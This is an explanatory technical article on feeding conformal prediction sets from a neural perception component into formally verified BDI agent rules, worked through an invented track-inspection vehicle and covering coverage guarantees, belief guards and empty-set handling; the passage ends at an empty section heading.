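# Conformal prediction sets as beliefs for verified symbolic decision rules

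## Perception, beliefs and verified rules

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that decides for itself what to do and when. Driverless cars, unmanned aircraft, satellites and rescue robots are all autonomous to some degree. Many such agents have two parts. A *perception component*, now usually a neural network, turns camera images or other sensor data into a statement about the current state of the world. A *decision layer*, a symbolic program made of explicit rules, uses that statement to choose an action.

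This division lets people check the rules. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes an unmanned aircraft built this way. An autopilot handles the continuous control needed to fly to a destination, and a separate decision-maker acts only when the destination changes or a fault occurs. Flying involves a huge, possibly infinite, range of conditions, but the decision-maker uses discrete facts, mostly yes-or-no, and software can work through their combinations.

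Whether the agent behaves well then depends on its rules and on the facts they receive. Logic can verify the rules, but the facts come from a learned model that is sometimes wrong, so any guarantee about them has to be statistical. Conformal prediction is one way to provide such a guarantee for a model's output.

In an invented example, an inspection vehicle runs along a track. Its camera films the track ahead, and a neural network labels each frame as clear, person or object (such as a fallen branch). The vehicle must stop for a person or an object and may continue if the track is clear. The example is simpler than any real system but raises the same difficulties.

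### Beliefs, guards and the reasoning cycle

Much of the work on verifying decision layers concerns belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs. Beliefs are the information the agent has about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. The terms come from everyday psychology, but the agent need not have mental states. In AgentSpeak, the ancestor of most BDI languages, a belief is an entry in a database. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) defines the belief base as a set of ground first-order predicates, meaning statements without variables, such as `clear` or `at(2,3)`. An agent "believes" a statement if it is in the base or follows from it.

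The programmer writes plans that say what to do given those beliefs. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, give the pattern as *trigger : guard ← body*. For the track vehicle a program could be as short as this:

```
obstacle :- person
obstacle :- object

+!advance : { B obstacle }  <-  stop
+!advance : { B clear }     <-  proceed
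```

The first two lines are belief rules that make the agent believe `obstacle` if it believes `person` or believes `object`. The other two lines are plans, both triggered by `+!advance`, the arrival of the goal of advancing. The conditions in braces are the *guards*, where `B` means "the agent believes", and a plan is available only while its guard holds. The body after the arrow lists the actions. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) gives a general form for AgentSpeak in which a guard can join several conditions by "and", and the language selects one plan if more than one qualifies.

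Guards can also test for the absence of a belief. Gwendolen, the BDI language that Dennis and colleagues use, applies the closed-world assumption, so the agent does not believe anything it cannot derive from its belief base. A guard that reads "does not believe there is an obstacle" therefore holds both when the track is empty and when the camera has missed an obstacle.

A BDI program runs in a loop called the *reasoning cycle*. *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (2016) describes the cycle of Jason, a well-known AgentSpeak interpreter, in four steps. The agent first updates its belief base from perception and messages. It then picks one event to handle. Next, it gathers the plans whose trigger matches that event and whose guard holds, and selects one. Finally, it chooses which of its current intentions to advance.

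Perception enters at the first step, in simplified form. In the satellite system that Dennis and colleagues built, an "abstraction engine" between the control system and the agent turns continuous readings into discrete beliefs. The control system works with a fuel pressure of 65.3, while the agent works with a belief such as "a thruster is broken", and its guards check only such beliefs, not the numeric reading.

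### What model checking proves

Model checking automatically searches every possible execution of a system and tests a stated property on each. Agent JPF, the model checker in these studies, runs the agent's actual code on a modified Java virtual machine, which can return to each point of choice and take the other branch. If an execution violates the property, the tool returns that execution as a counterexample.

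A model checker cannot run the real world that provides an agent's inputs, so Dennis and colleagues supply perceptions at random. Each time the agent queries its sensors, the checker explores one branch in which the report arrives and another in which it does not. The result therefore holds whatever the sensors report, and in whatever order.

Dennis gives a minimal example in a later overview, also titled *Verifying Autonomous Systems*. An agent has one plan to stop if it believes there is an obstacle and another to follow a path if it believes there is one. The property to check is that an agent which believes there is an obstacle will try to stop. The agent may hold either belief, both or neither, so the checker explores four executions. If the programmer has given the path plan priority, the checker finds the mistake in the execution where the agent holds both beliefs, because the agent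 follows the path. Dennis describes such errors, where several things happen at once and the priorities are wrong, as typical of what the method finds.

The search grows quickly. Checking one property of a cruise control with four possible perceptions took 4,906 states and just over 32 minutes. Dennis then assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe, which cut the search to 1,677 states and about eight minutes. Drivers can break this assumption, so a separate program has to check for violations while the system runs.

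What such a proof establishes is narrower than safety in the ordinary sense. In temporal logic, where □ means "at all future moments", a conventional safety proof aims at

□ ¬bad

whereas Dennis and colleagues aim at

□ B ¬bad

that is, at every moment the agent believes that nothing bad is the case. The same shift appears in the aviation rules that Fisher, Dennis and Webster checked, one of which requires aircraft approaching head-on to turn right. Their verified version is that if the agent believes an object is approaching head-on, then it believes that its own direction is to the right. Both halves are beliefs. No aircraft, and no sky, appears in the formula.

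A *verified rule* is a decision rule with a proof that it satisfies a stated property whenever the beliefs given to it are true.

### When the belief is false

Set the stopping rule beside what a person on the track would want from it.

- Proved: if the agent believes there is an obstacle, it tries to stop.
- Wanted: if there is an obstacle, the agent tries to stop.
- Missing: if there is an obstacle, the agent believes there is one.

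The missing line is a claim about the camera and the network, and no amount of checking the decision layer will supply it. Suppose a person is on the track and the belief base holds only `clear`. The guard of the stopping plan fails and the vehicle proceeds. The verified rule is still perfectly intact, because an "if" statement whose condition is false counts as true. (The opposite error, a belief in an obstacle that is not there, costs a needless stop.)

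Dennis and colleagues acknowledge the gap between what a robot believes and what is true, and they bridge it in their proof with explicit assumptions. Their rescue robot searches a three-by-three grid for a buried human. To get from "the robot believes it has found the human" to "the robot has found the human", they assume *correct sensors*, meaning that the robot believes it can see a human if and only if the two are in the same square. With a similar assumption about the motors, and a third that the human stays put, they prove that the robot eventually finds the human.

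This reasoning is sound, but its assumption is unrealistic for a neural network, because it has to hold at every moment and a single misread frame makes it false. The monitoring program from the cruise-control study doesn't help much here. It can flag a combination or sequence of perceptions that the proof had ruled out, but it can't distinguish a wrong "clear" in a plausible sequence from a correct one.

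A false belief can be harmless if it is corrected before a decision depends on it. *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (2022) describes a car that is waiting to turn and has mistaken a slow car for a fast one. It does not have to decide at once, and it corrects the belief before deciding. The track vehicle may not have a chance to correct a false belief before it has to decide.

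Fisher, Dennis and Webster defend limiting the proof to an agent's choices on two grounds. First, nobody can model the real world precisely, so a proof about real outcomes would rest on a partly wrong model. Second, people judge one another in much the same way. They consider someone to have acted competently if that person took all the available information into account and made the safest choice they could see, even if the outcome was bad. The proof distinguishes an agent that knowingly chose a dangerous action from one that was misinformed, which is useful in an accident inquiry but less useful to anyone the accident harmed. The three researchers divide the analysis of an autonomous system into whether its choices are correct given its beliefs and whether those beliefs are accurate. They acknowledge that they have addressed only the first question, and name uncertainty and probability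 as the most important remaining work.

### Why one best guess is a weak interface

Twelve years later, the second half of that analysis was still largely unresolved. In *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, Agiollo and Omicini (2025) surveyed 98 papers that put machine learning into BDI or similar agents. Only eight appear in their table on sensing. They found no framework for connecting modern learned perception to Jason or similar systems, and they consider turning network outputs into reliable beliefs an unsolved problem because networks can be unreliable or overconfident. One system they describe, from 2024, uses a network's output directly as a belief, which determines which plans are available.

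For one frame of the track, the network assigns 0.70 to clear, 0.22 to person and 0.08 to object. The interface keeps only the label with the highest score, so the belief base receives `clear`, the second plan's guard holds, and the vehicle proceeds. Scores of 0.99, 0.006 and 0.004 would have led to the same belief and action. The interface discards the 0.30 that the network assigned to a person or object being on the track, so no rule can use it.

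Passing the score along does not solve the problem by itself, because the guard would then need a cut-off, such as "proceed only if clear scores above 0.95", and the programmer would need to know how often a frame above the cut-off has a person in it. If the scores were true frequencies, this would be at most one frame in twenty. But a network can score a label at 0.97 and be right much less than 97% of the time, and the programmer cannot tell this from the score alone.

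Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a *prediction set* that contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, where the designer picks the *miss rate* α in advance. The method uses labelled examples kept out of training to decide which labels go in the set. The guarantee holds even if the network's scores are inaccurate, provided that those examples and the new ones are exchangeable, which means roughly that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference.

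For the frame above, the set might be {clear, person}. The agent then believes that the track is clear or there is a person on it, and the decision layer has to account for both possibilities. One way to do this is with a *shield*, a filter that here allows an action only if it is acceptable for every state in the set. A weaker condition replaces the missing line of the argument. It requires that, for a new frame, the belief is true with probability at least 1 − α, which a real camera has some chance of meeting.

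### Where the idea came from

The statistical and logical halves of this approach developed separately. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik proposed the first version of conformal prediction in 1998, and a year later Craig Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk published the form best known today. Early versions could require retraining the model for every new example. In 2002, Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced a variant that trains the model once and calibrates it on separate data, which makes the method practical for neural networks.

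BDI programming goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on human planning and to the Procedural Reasoning System, a planning program that Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky presented in 1987. Anand Rao distilled its main features into AgentSpeak in 1996. Vieira and colleagues cite papers from 2003 and 2004 on model checking AgentSpeak programs. By 2013, Fisher, Dennis and Webster had reported verified decision-makers for simulated rescue robots, satellites and unmanned aircraft.

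Researchers began combining the two lines of work in the 2020s. *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (2023), for example, builds prediction sets over the decisions of a language model that plans robot missions specified in temporal logic. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) surveys the field and cites work on controllers that act on uncertain perception. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) is closest to the track example. It applies conformal prediction to a taxiing aircraft's perception network and passes the resulting sets to a shield. The shield is derived from a Markov decision process, a model of states, actions and transition probabilities, rather than from a BDI program, so the paper leaves open how a guard should test a belief that names several states at once.

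## Building a prediction set and reading its promise

The most widely used form of conformal prediction is the *split* form, the 2002 variant that trains the network once and then calibrates on separate labelled examples, the *calibration data*. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a recipe that comes down to four steps:

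1. Choose a *score*, a number that is larger the worse a candidate label fits an observation. A common choice is one minus the probability that the network assigns to the label.
2. Compute the score of the true label for each of the n calibration examples.
3. Sort these n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean "round up", and α is the miss rate.
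4. For a new observation, compute the score of every possible label and keep each label whose score does not exceed the threshold.

The labels that remain are the prediction set. Only the first step calls for judgement, and the rest is sorting and counting.

### A threshold for the track vehicle

Suppose the inspection vehicle's engineers label one frame from each of 19 trips. They run the network on each frame and record the true label's score. From lowest to highest, the scores are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.09, 0.11, 0.13, 0.16, 0.20, 0.25, 0.31, 0.40, 0.52, 0.66, 0.82 and 0.95. The network badly misread the two frames with the highest scores, giving the true label probabilities of only 0.18 and 0.05.

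With α = 0.1, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest score is 0.82. The vehicle therefore keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.18. In the uncertain frame described earlier, the network assigned 0.70 to clear, 0.22 to person and 0.08 to object, so the set is {clear, person}. In the confident frame, the probabilities were 0.99, 0.006 and 0.004, so the set is {clear}.

Other miss rates give other sets from the same 19 frames:

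| Miss rate α | Rank k | Threshold | Set for the uncertain frame | Set for the confident frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 16 | 0.52 | {clear} | {clear} |
| 0.10 | 18 | 0.82 | {clear, person} | {clear} |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.95 | {clear, person, object} | {clear} |
| 0.04 | 20 | infinite | {clear, person, object} | {clear, person, object} |

In the last row, 20 × 0.96 is 19.2, which rounds up to 20, but there are only 19 scores. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* therefore adds an infinite score to the list before taking the threshold. The 20th smallest score is then infinity, so every label passes in every frame. The resulting set, {clear, person, object}, always contains the true label and so meets the 96% coverage requirement, but it doesn't help the vehicle choose an action because it rules nothing out.

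To avoid this, n must be at least (1 − α)/α, which is 19 examples for a miss rate of 0.05, 24 for 0.04, 99 for 0.01 and 999 for 0.001. These minimums depend only on α, so a better network does not lower them.

### Why the coverage holds

The proof compares the new frame's score with the calibration scores. Take the 19 calibration frames together with the new one, and consider the score of the true label in each. Nobody knows the new frame's true label yet, but it has one, and that label has a score. If the 20 frames are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to be the smallest of the 20, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. (Assume for now that no two scores are equal.)

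The prediction set contains the true label exactly when the new score is no larger than the 18th smallest calibration score. This happens when the new score ranks 18th or lower among all 20, which has probability 18/20 = 0.90. In general,

P(the set contains the true label) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Rounding up adds less than 1 to k, so the same probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With 825 calibration examples and α = 0.05, k is 785 and the coverage is 785/826, or about 0.9504. The method therefore gives hardly more coverage than the designer requested.

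Tied scores do not affect the lower bound on coverage, but they can push coverage above the upper bound. For example, if a faulty network assigned a probability of one third to each label in every frame, every score would be two thirds, every set would contain all three labels, and coverage would be 100%.

The argument holds even if the network is poor. A poor network gives high scores to many true labels, which raises the threshold and enlarges the sets. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case of a score that is random noise. The resulting sets are useless, because they are random collections of labels just large enough to reach the target coverage. The proof does require the score to be fixed before calibration. If the engineers calibrated on frames from the training set, the network would probably fit those frames too well, and the threshold would be too low for new frames.

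*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) does the same ranking label by label. Each candidate label gets a *p-value*, which is one plus the number of calibration scores at least as bad as its own, all divided by n + 1. The p-value measures how ordinary the label's score would be if the label were true, and the method keeps labels whose p-value is above α. For the uncertain frame, the p-values are 0.35 for clear, 0.15 for person and 0.10 for object, so at α = 0.1 object is dropped because its p-value only equals α. The three p-values add up to 0.60, and a rule that treated them as probabilities that the track is clear or blocked would be wrong.

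### After calibration, the coverage is fixed but unknown

The 0.90 in the proof is an average over the random draws of both the 19 calibration frames and the new frame. To check it by experiment, one would collect 19 new calibration frames, compute a threshold from them, test it on one more frame, and repeat this many times.

*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* includes such a check for a simulated robot with noisy sensors and a coverage target of 95%. Over 500 repetitions, coverage was 96.3% with 100 calibration samples, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000. These differences are small enough to be chance. More calibration data did not clearly bring average coverage closer to the target, and it should not be expected to.

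A real vehicle calibrates only once. After its threshold is set at 0.82, its coverage over all future frames is fixed and may be above or below 0.90. If the 19 calibration frames happened to be easy, the threshold is too low, and the vehicle will miss the true state more often than planned for as long as it uses that threshold.

We know exactly how far off the coverage may be when the frames are independent draws from one distribution and the scores are continuous. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, derive this by replacing each score with its percentile among the scores of all possible frames. The percentiles of the 19 calibration scores are then independent random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The threshold is the 18th smallest score, and the coverage is its percentile. This percentile follows a Beta distribution, one of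 a standard family of distributions between 0 and 1. In general, when the threshold is the kth smallest of n calibration scores, the coverage follows Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

For the track vehicle this is Beta(18, 2), with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.065. The vehicle's actual coverage has about a 42% chance of being below 0.90 and about an 8% chance of being below 0.80. With 825 calibration frames and α = 0.05, the distribution is Beta(785, 41), with a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of about 0.008, so the coverage will nearly always be between 0.93 and 0.97. Quadrupling the calibration data roughly halves the spread. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 examples for most purposes, which at α = 0.1 usually gives coverage between 0.88 and 0.92.

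Independence is a stronger condition than the exchangeability that the rank argument needs. Suppose the engineers have a fixed stock of 20 frames, shuffle them, calibrate on 19 and test on the one left over. The frames are exchangeable, and average coverage is still 90%. But the 19 calibration frames determine which frame is left, so coverage given the calibration data is 1 if the set contains that frame's true label and 0 if it doesn't. The Beta distribution does not describe this coverage.

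### Probably approximately correct sets

A designer who gets only one calibration dataset may want protection against an unlucky draw. A *probably approximately correct* (PAC) set guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration data, the miss rate on future cases is at most α. The set is "approximately correct" if its miss rate is at most α, and "probably" so because up to a fraction δ of calibration draws may produce a set that exceeds α.

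Vovk showed that split conformal prediction already has this form, with a somewhat larger miss rate than the nominal one. If the designer runs the method at a miss rate of α′, then with probability 1 − δ the true miss rate is at most

α′ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

To obtain a PAC set for α, one subtracts the square-root term from α and calibrates at the lower rate. With 825 frames, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the term is about 0.043, which leaves a nominal miss rate of 0.007. This raises the threshold from the 785th smallest score to the 820th and makes the sets larger.

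Much of that increase occurs because the formula is crude. Vovk also gives an exact condition based on the binomial distribution, under which the 795th smallest score is enough. The exact condition is quick to compute, so the simple formula is mainly useful for seeing how the quantities relate.

The 19-frame calibration set is too small to support this kind of guarantee. Even if the vehicle used the largest of its 19 scores as the threshold, there would be a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) that its coverage was below 90%. To have 95% confidence in 90% coverage without always returning the full set, the engineers would need at least 29 frames.

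These results hold for split conformal prediction but can fail for full conformal prediction, which refits the model for every candidate label and uses all the data for both training and calibration. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a contrived score for which coverage drops to zero in nearly a fraction α of training draws, although the average over draws remains correct. Ordinary scores may behave much better, but no general theorem guarantees it.

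### Choosing the score

Every score gives the same average coverage, so the choice of score affects the size of the sets and which frames get the large ones. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* reports no general rule for choosing one.

Scoring each label by one minus its probability gives the smallest sets on average, according to Angelopoulos and Bates, but it tends to cover hard groups of cases too little and easy ones too much. The track example shows how this can happen. Suppose that at dusk the network assigns 0.84 to clear, 0.10 to person and 0.06 to object. At the threshold of 0.82, the set contains only clear, because a label needs a probability of at least 0.18 to be included. The network gives a total probability of 0.16 to something being in the way, but this score uses each label's probability separately.

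*Adaptive prediction sets* use a cumulative score instead. The method ranks the labels from most to least likely and adds up their probabilities, up to and including the candidate label's. In the dusk frame, the scores are 0.84 for clear, 0.94 for person and 1.00 for object. The engineers again use calibration to find the total at which to stop adding labels, because the network's probabilities are not exactly right. If they were, the engineers could stop once the total reached 0.90.

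Suppose the threshold is 0.90. In the dusk frame, clear alone does not reach 0.90, so the set also includes person, giving {clear, person}. In the confident frame, clear alone passes 0.90, so the set is {clear}. Angelopoulos and Bates include the label that takes the total past the threshold. Without that label, the confident frame's set would be empty, because even its best label scores 0.99. Adding a label cannot lower coverage, so the guarantee still holds.

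The cumulative score can produce large prediction sets when there are many labels. A network that sorts images into a thousand categories may spread some probability thinly over hundreds of them, and the method may have to add many labels with near-zero probability before the total is high enough. A *regularised* version adds a penalty to a label's score for each place it ranks below a chosen cut-off, so labels far down the ranking get high scores and drop out of the set. The engineers compute the calibration scores with the same penalty, so average coverage is unaffected. With only three labels, there are few low-ranked labels to remove.

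A small average set size may not be the right aim for an agent that acts on its sets, because a score can achieve it by returning one label in frames where two were plausible, which is where a false belief is most likely. Large sets do have real drawbacks, and Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026) even call them "operationally useless" in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*. But Angelopoulos and Bates consider it essential in practice that hard inputs get larger sets, and they point out that the coverage guarantee does not ensure this.

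They suggest checking for it with a *size-stratified* test, which measures coverage separately for sets of one label, two labels and so on. The vehicle's engineers should care most about the sets of one label, because the vehicle proceeds when its set is {clear}. Suppose that out of 1,000 frames, 500 get the full set and 500 get a single label. 90% coverage allows 100 misses. The full sets always contain the true label, so all 100 misses would fall among the single labels, which would be right only 80% of the time.

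### Coverage for each individual input

No useful method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual frame, whatever it shows, without further assumptions about the data. Coverage of this kind is usually called *conditional coverage*, and guaranteeing it would rule out any hidden group of badly covered frames.

Vovk proved this in 2012, building on a lemma by Lei and Wasserman. His result applies to inputs with zero probability of occurring exactly, as with any measurement on a continuous scale. If a method has coverage 1 − α at each such input for every possible distribution of the data, then at almost every such input each label, even a plainly wrong one, must appear in the set with probability at least 1 − α. With three labels and α = 0.1, the set for a frame would contain at least 2.7 labels on average, even when the track is empty in bright sunlight.

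Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove a closely related theorem with an argument that is easy to follow in the track example. We can pick any frame, such as a sunny picture of an empty track, and any label, such as "object". We then imagine a second world that differs from the real one only in that, with some tiny probability ε, the camera delivers exactly this picture and an object really is on the track.

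In the second world, that exact picture always comes with an object, because it has no chance of appearing otherwise. A method with 90% coverage at every input must therefore include the label object in the set for this picture at least 90% of the time. But the method has only n calibration frames, and the probability that they distinguish the two worlds is at most nε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the method must behave nearly the same way in both worlds. It must then include object about 90% of the time in the real world too, and the same reasoning applies to every other label and picture.

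A trivial method meets the requirement by ignoring the picture and returning all the labels with probability 0.9 and no labels otherwise. According to the theorem, any method that works for all distributions includes each label at least as often as this one does. This holds even when the real distribution is simple and well behaved, because the method must also work for distributions that are not.

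A digital camera can produce only a finite number of pictures, but there are so many that a given frame will practically never appear in the calibration data, so the argument still holds with a negligible correction.

There are two ways around the theorem, and each gives up part of the demand. The first is to assume something about the distribution. Vovk cites useful sets with coverage at each input under a standard linear model with normally distributed errors, but a comparable assumption seems hard to defend for camera images. The second is to ask for coverage within groups of inputs rather than at each input. If the engineers sort frames into daylight, dusk and tunnel before they look at the calibration scores, they can compute each group's threshold from that group's frames alone. The rank argument then applies within each group, so each group gets 90% coverage.

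At α = 0.1, each group needs at least nine calibration frames of its own to avoid the full set, so 19 frames are too few for three groups. Splitting 825 frames equally among three groups leaves 275 in each. At α = 0.05, the standard deviation of the coverage within a group is then about 0.013, compared with 0.008 for the undivided data.

### Is average coverage enough to act on?

Some of the people who developed the theory have pointed out that average coverage can hide large differences between groups. Vovk imagines a predictor with an advertised error rate of 5% that is wrong for 10% of men and 0% of women, and remarks that both groups could object to the figure. Angelopoulos and Bates give a starker example, in which one group makes up 90% of the population and the other 10%. If the sets always contain the true answer for the large group and always miss it for the small one, coverage is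 still 90%.

The vehicle could be in a similar position. If a person is on the track in 2% of frames, sets that missed every person and were right about everything else would have 98% coverage, comfortably above the 90% target. The stopping rule would remain verified, and it would never fire for a person. (Separate calibration for each true state rules out this particular failure.)

One answer to this criticism is that an average is enough for some decisions. If every miss does about the same harm, the expected harm over a long period of service depends on the average miss rate, which conformal prediction bounds without assuming anything about the network. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* also notes that averaged guarantees like this one are common among statistical techniques that work with limited data, so a different technique would not necessarily avoid the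 problem.

Some methods can improve coverage for individual inputs, even though nobody can guarantee it. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists several that have helped in experiments, such as training scores that adapt to the input and giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new one. Such improvements have to be measured on test data for each application.

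The first answer does not help the vehicle much, because missing a person is far worse than stopping needlessly. Vovk makes the same point about spam filters, where losing a genuine message does more harm than letting an advertisement through, and he proposes different miss rates for different categories. This is probably the most practical response for a verified agent too. The engineers decide in advance which groups of cases matter, set a miss rate for each and collect enough calibration data to support it. For a group that nobody thought of, such as people in dark clothing at dusk, only the average guarantee applies.

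## Turning prediction sets into logical beliefs

The track vehicle's plans test beliefs such as `clear` and `obstacle`, but its camera now supplies a set of possible states, such as {clear, person}, so the program needs a rule for converting the set into beliefs. Under one simple rule, the agent believes a statement is *true* if it holds in every state in the set, believes it is *false* if it holds in none, and treats it as *unknown* if it holds in only some.

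| Prediction set | clear | person | obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| {clear} | true | false | false |
| {clear, person} | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| {person, object} | false | unknown | true |
| {clear, person, object} | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The set {person, object} leaves open whether a person or a branch is ahead, but both labels mean that something is in the way, which is all the stopping rule needs. Standard conformal prediction treats labels as a flat list and ignores relationships between them. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (den Hengst, Blin and colleagues, 2025) points out this limitation and proposes a version for labels arranged in a hierarchy. The three-valued reading recovers some of that structure after calibration, because the programmer can write statements that group the labels in any way.

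The agent has to apply its belief rules to each possible state separately, then keep what it derives in all of them. For example, the vehicle's program derives `obstacle` from `person` and also from `object`. Given {person, object}, the agent derives `obstacle` in both states and so believes it. If the agent decided which labels to believe before applying the rules, it would believe neither label and derive nothing, so the stopping plan would not be available.

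Compound statements need the same care. Given {clear, person}, both "clear" and "person" are unknown, but "clear or person" is true in every state the set allows. A logic that computes "or" from the truth values of its two parts would return "unknown", which is safe but loses the information that the camera's prediction set rules out an object.

### A single miss rate for every conclusion

Suppose the prediction set contains the true state. Any statement that holds in every state in the set then holds in the true one, and any statement that holds in none of them is false in the true one. All the agent's conclusions are therefore correct together. A false conclusion can occur only if the set leaves out the true state, so

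P(at least one conclusion is false) ≤ P(the set misses the true state) ≤ α.

The bound does not depend on the number of conclusions. Three possible states give eight statements that differ in which states make them true. Ten yes-or-no properties give 1,024 states and more than 10³⁰⁰ such statements, but the total miss probability is still at most α. Testing each statement separately, with a 5% chance of error for each, would not give this guarantee.

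Whenever a set misses the true state, at least one conclusion is false, namely that the true state is in the set. But this error may be harmless. For example, if the set is {object} and the camera is pointed at a person, the agent still correctly believes `obstacle` and stops.

### Errors among the frames judged clear

The miss rate limits how often the vehicle wrongly concludes "clear", counted over all frames. Anyone who has to rely on that conclusion will want to know something else: when the vehicle concludes that the track is clear, how often is it wrong? By the definition of conditional probability,

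P("clear" is wrong, given that the agent concludes it) ≤ α / P(the agent concludes "clear").

If the vehicle concludes "clear" in 90% of frames, a miss rate of 0.05 means that up to 5.6% of those conclusions can be wrong. If it concludes "clear" in only 10% of frames, up to 50% can be wrong, which happens if every miss falls in those frames.

Misses tend to collect in the smaller sets, because a set containing every label is never wrong. Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, give the example of a clinic that refers a patient for more tests when the prediction set contains both "healthy" and "sick". The clinic needs to know the error rate among the patients it does not refer, which the usual guarantee does not provide.

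Knowing how common obstacles are can tighten the limit. If something is on the track in only 2% of frames, the vehicle can wrongly judge the track clear in at most 2% of all frames, or 20% of those it judges clear. Per-state coverage, which holds separately for each true state, helps more. If the sets include the true label for at least 95% of people and 95% of objects, a wrong "clear" occurs in at most 5% of that 2%, which is 0.1% of all frames and 1% of those judged clear. This calculation depends on the 2% staying the same after deployment.

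A more general remedy is to control the *false coverage rate*, the expected share of wrong sets among those the user selects. *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (Gazin, Heller and colleagues, 2024) introduced two procedures for this, InfoSP and InfoSCOP. Users decide which sets count as informative, such as small ones or ones that exclude a particular value.

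InfoSP works on a batch of cases, here frames. For the track vehicle, a set is informative if it excludes both person and object. InfoSP first finds the smallest miss rate at which each frame's set becomes informative. It then finds the largest number r of frames whose sets are all informative at the reduced miss rate αr/m, where m is the batch size. If m is 1,000, α is 0.05 and r is 100, InfoSP selects those 100 frames and builds their sets at a miss rate of 0.005. In expectation, at most 5% of the selected sets are wrong. The lower miss rate requires at least 199 calibration examples.

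When few frames qualify, the reduced miss rate becomes very small and InfoSP can be needlessly cautious. InfoSCOP first uses half of the calibration data to screen out unpromising cases, but Solomon and colleagues say it is unclear how best to tune that step. Their own method starts by assuming that the probability of every label is known. It scores each candidate set higher for being small and likely to contain the true label, and applies a penalty if the probability of containing that label is below 1 − α. In their example, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and α = 0.1, the method reports only the top label when the penalty is low, the top two when it is higher, and nothing when it is very high. Real networks only estimate these probabilities, so the method uses calibration data to correct the policy.

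InfoSP needs the whole batch before it selects anything, but a moving vehicle must process each frame as it arrives. Solomon and colleagues offer a variant for cases that arrive one at a time, with a guarantee for each case. Their results assume that all examples are independent draws from one distribution, and consecutive camera frames don't meet this assumption.

### When absence of belief looks like safety

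Gwendolen, the language introduced earlier, treats anything the agent cannot derive as false. A programmer might therefore have written the vehicle's second plan in either of these ways:

```
+!advance : { B clear }         <-  proceed
+!advance : { not B obstacle }  <-  proceed
```

While the camera returned a single label, the two lines behaved identically, because every frame was either clear or showed an obstacle. With prediction sets, they can behave differently. Given {clear, person}, the agent believes neither `clear` nor `obstacle`, so the first guard fails but the second holds, and the vehicle drives on even though its perception component has detected a possible person on the track.

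Model checking the original property would not reveal this, because both versions satisfy it. That property only requires the agent to try to stop when it believes there is an obstacle. The engineers should instead check that whenever the agent proceeds, it believes the track is clear. The checker finds a counterexample to the second version, in the execution where the agent holds neither belief. The first version provably satisfies this new property, so the vehicle proceeds only if it believes `clear`. Coverage ensures that this belief is false in at most a fraction α of frames on average, so the vehicle proceeds towards an obstacle at most that often.

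A guard can safely test for a missing belief if the action that follows is the cautious one. For example, "Stop if you do not believe the track is clear" applies both when the agent believes there is an obstacle and when it does not know whether there is one. This rule also fills a gap in the original program, which has no plan for the second case because the guards `B obstacle` and `B clear` both fail.

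### When the set is empty

A prediction set can be empty if no label fits the observation well enough. At α = 0.2, the vehicle's threshold was 0.52, so a label needed a probability of at least 0.48. Suppose the network assigns 0.45 to clear, 0.35 to person and 0.20 to object. None of them qualifies, and the set is empty. (At α = 0.1 this could not happen, because the cut-off is 0.18 and one of three labels must have a probability of at least a third.)

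In logic, a statement about all members of an empty set is true because there is no counterexample. Most programming languages follow the same convention, so a function that checks whether a belief holds in every state returns `true` for both `clear` and `obstacle` when there are no states. The agent then believes both that the track is clear and that there is an obstacle, and runs whichever plan has priority.

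The program should check for an empty set before it derives any beliefs, and raise an alarm if the set is empty. It can then replace the empty set with the full set of labels, since adding labels never lowers coverage. With the full set, both `clear` and `obstacle` are unknown, so a guard that requires a known clear track correctly fails. Keeping only the best label would also preserve coverage, but the program would then derive definite beliefs from the frames where the network is least certain.

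An alarm on empty sets also helps engineers monitor the miss rate. An empty set always misses the true state, so the share of empty sets in service is a lower limit on the miss rate. Engineers can measure this share without labelling any frames. If a vehicle calibrated at α = 0.05 on plenty of data returns empty sets in 15% of frames over a long period, the deployment data no longer match the calibration data.

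### Several properties at once

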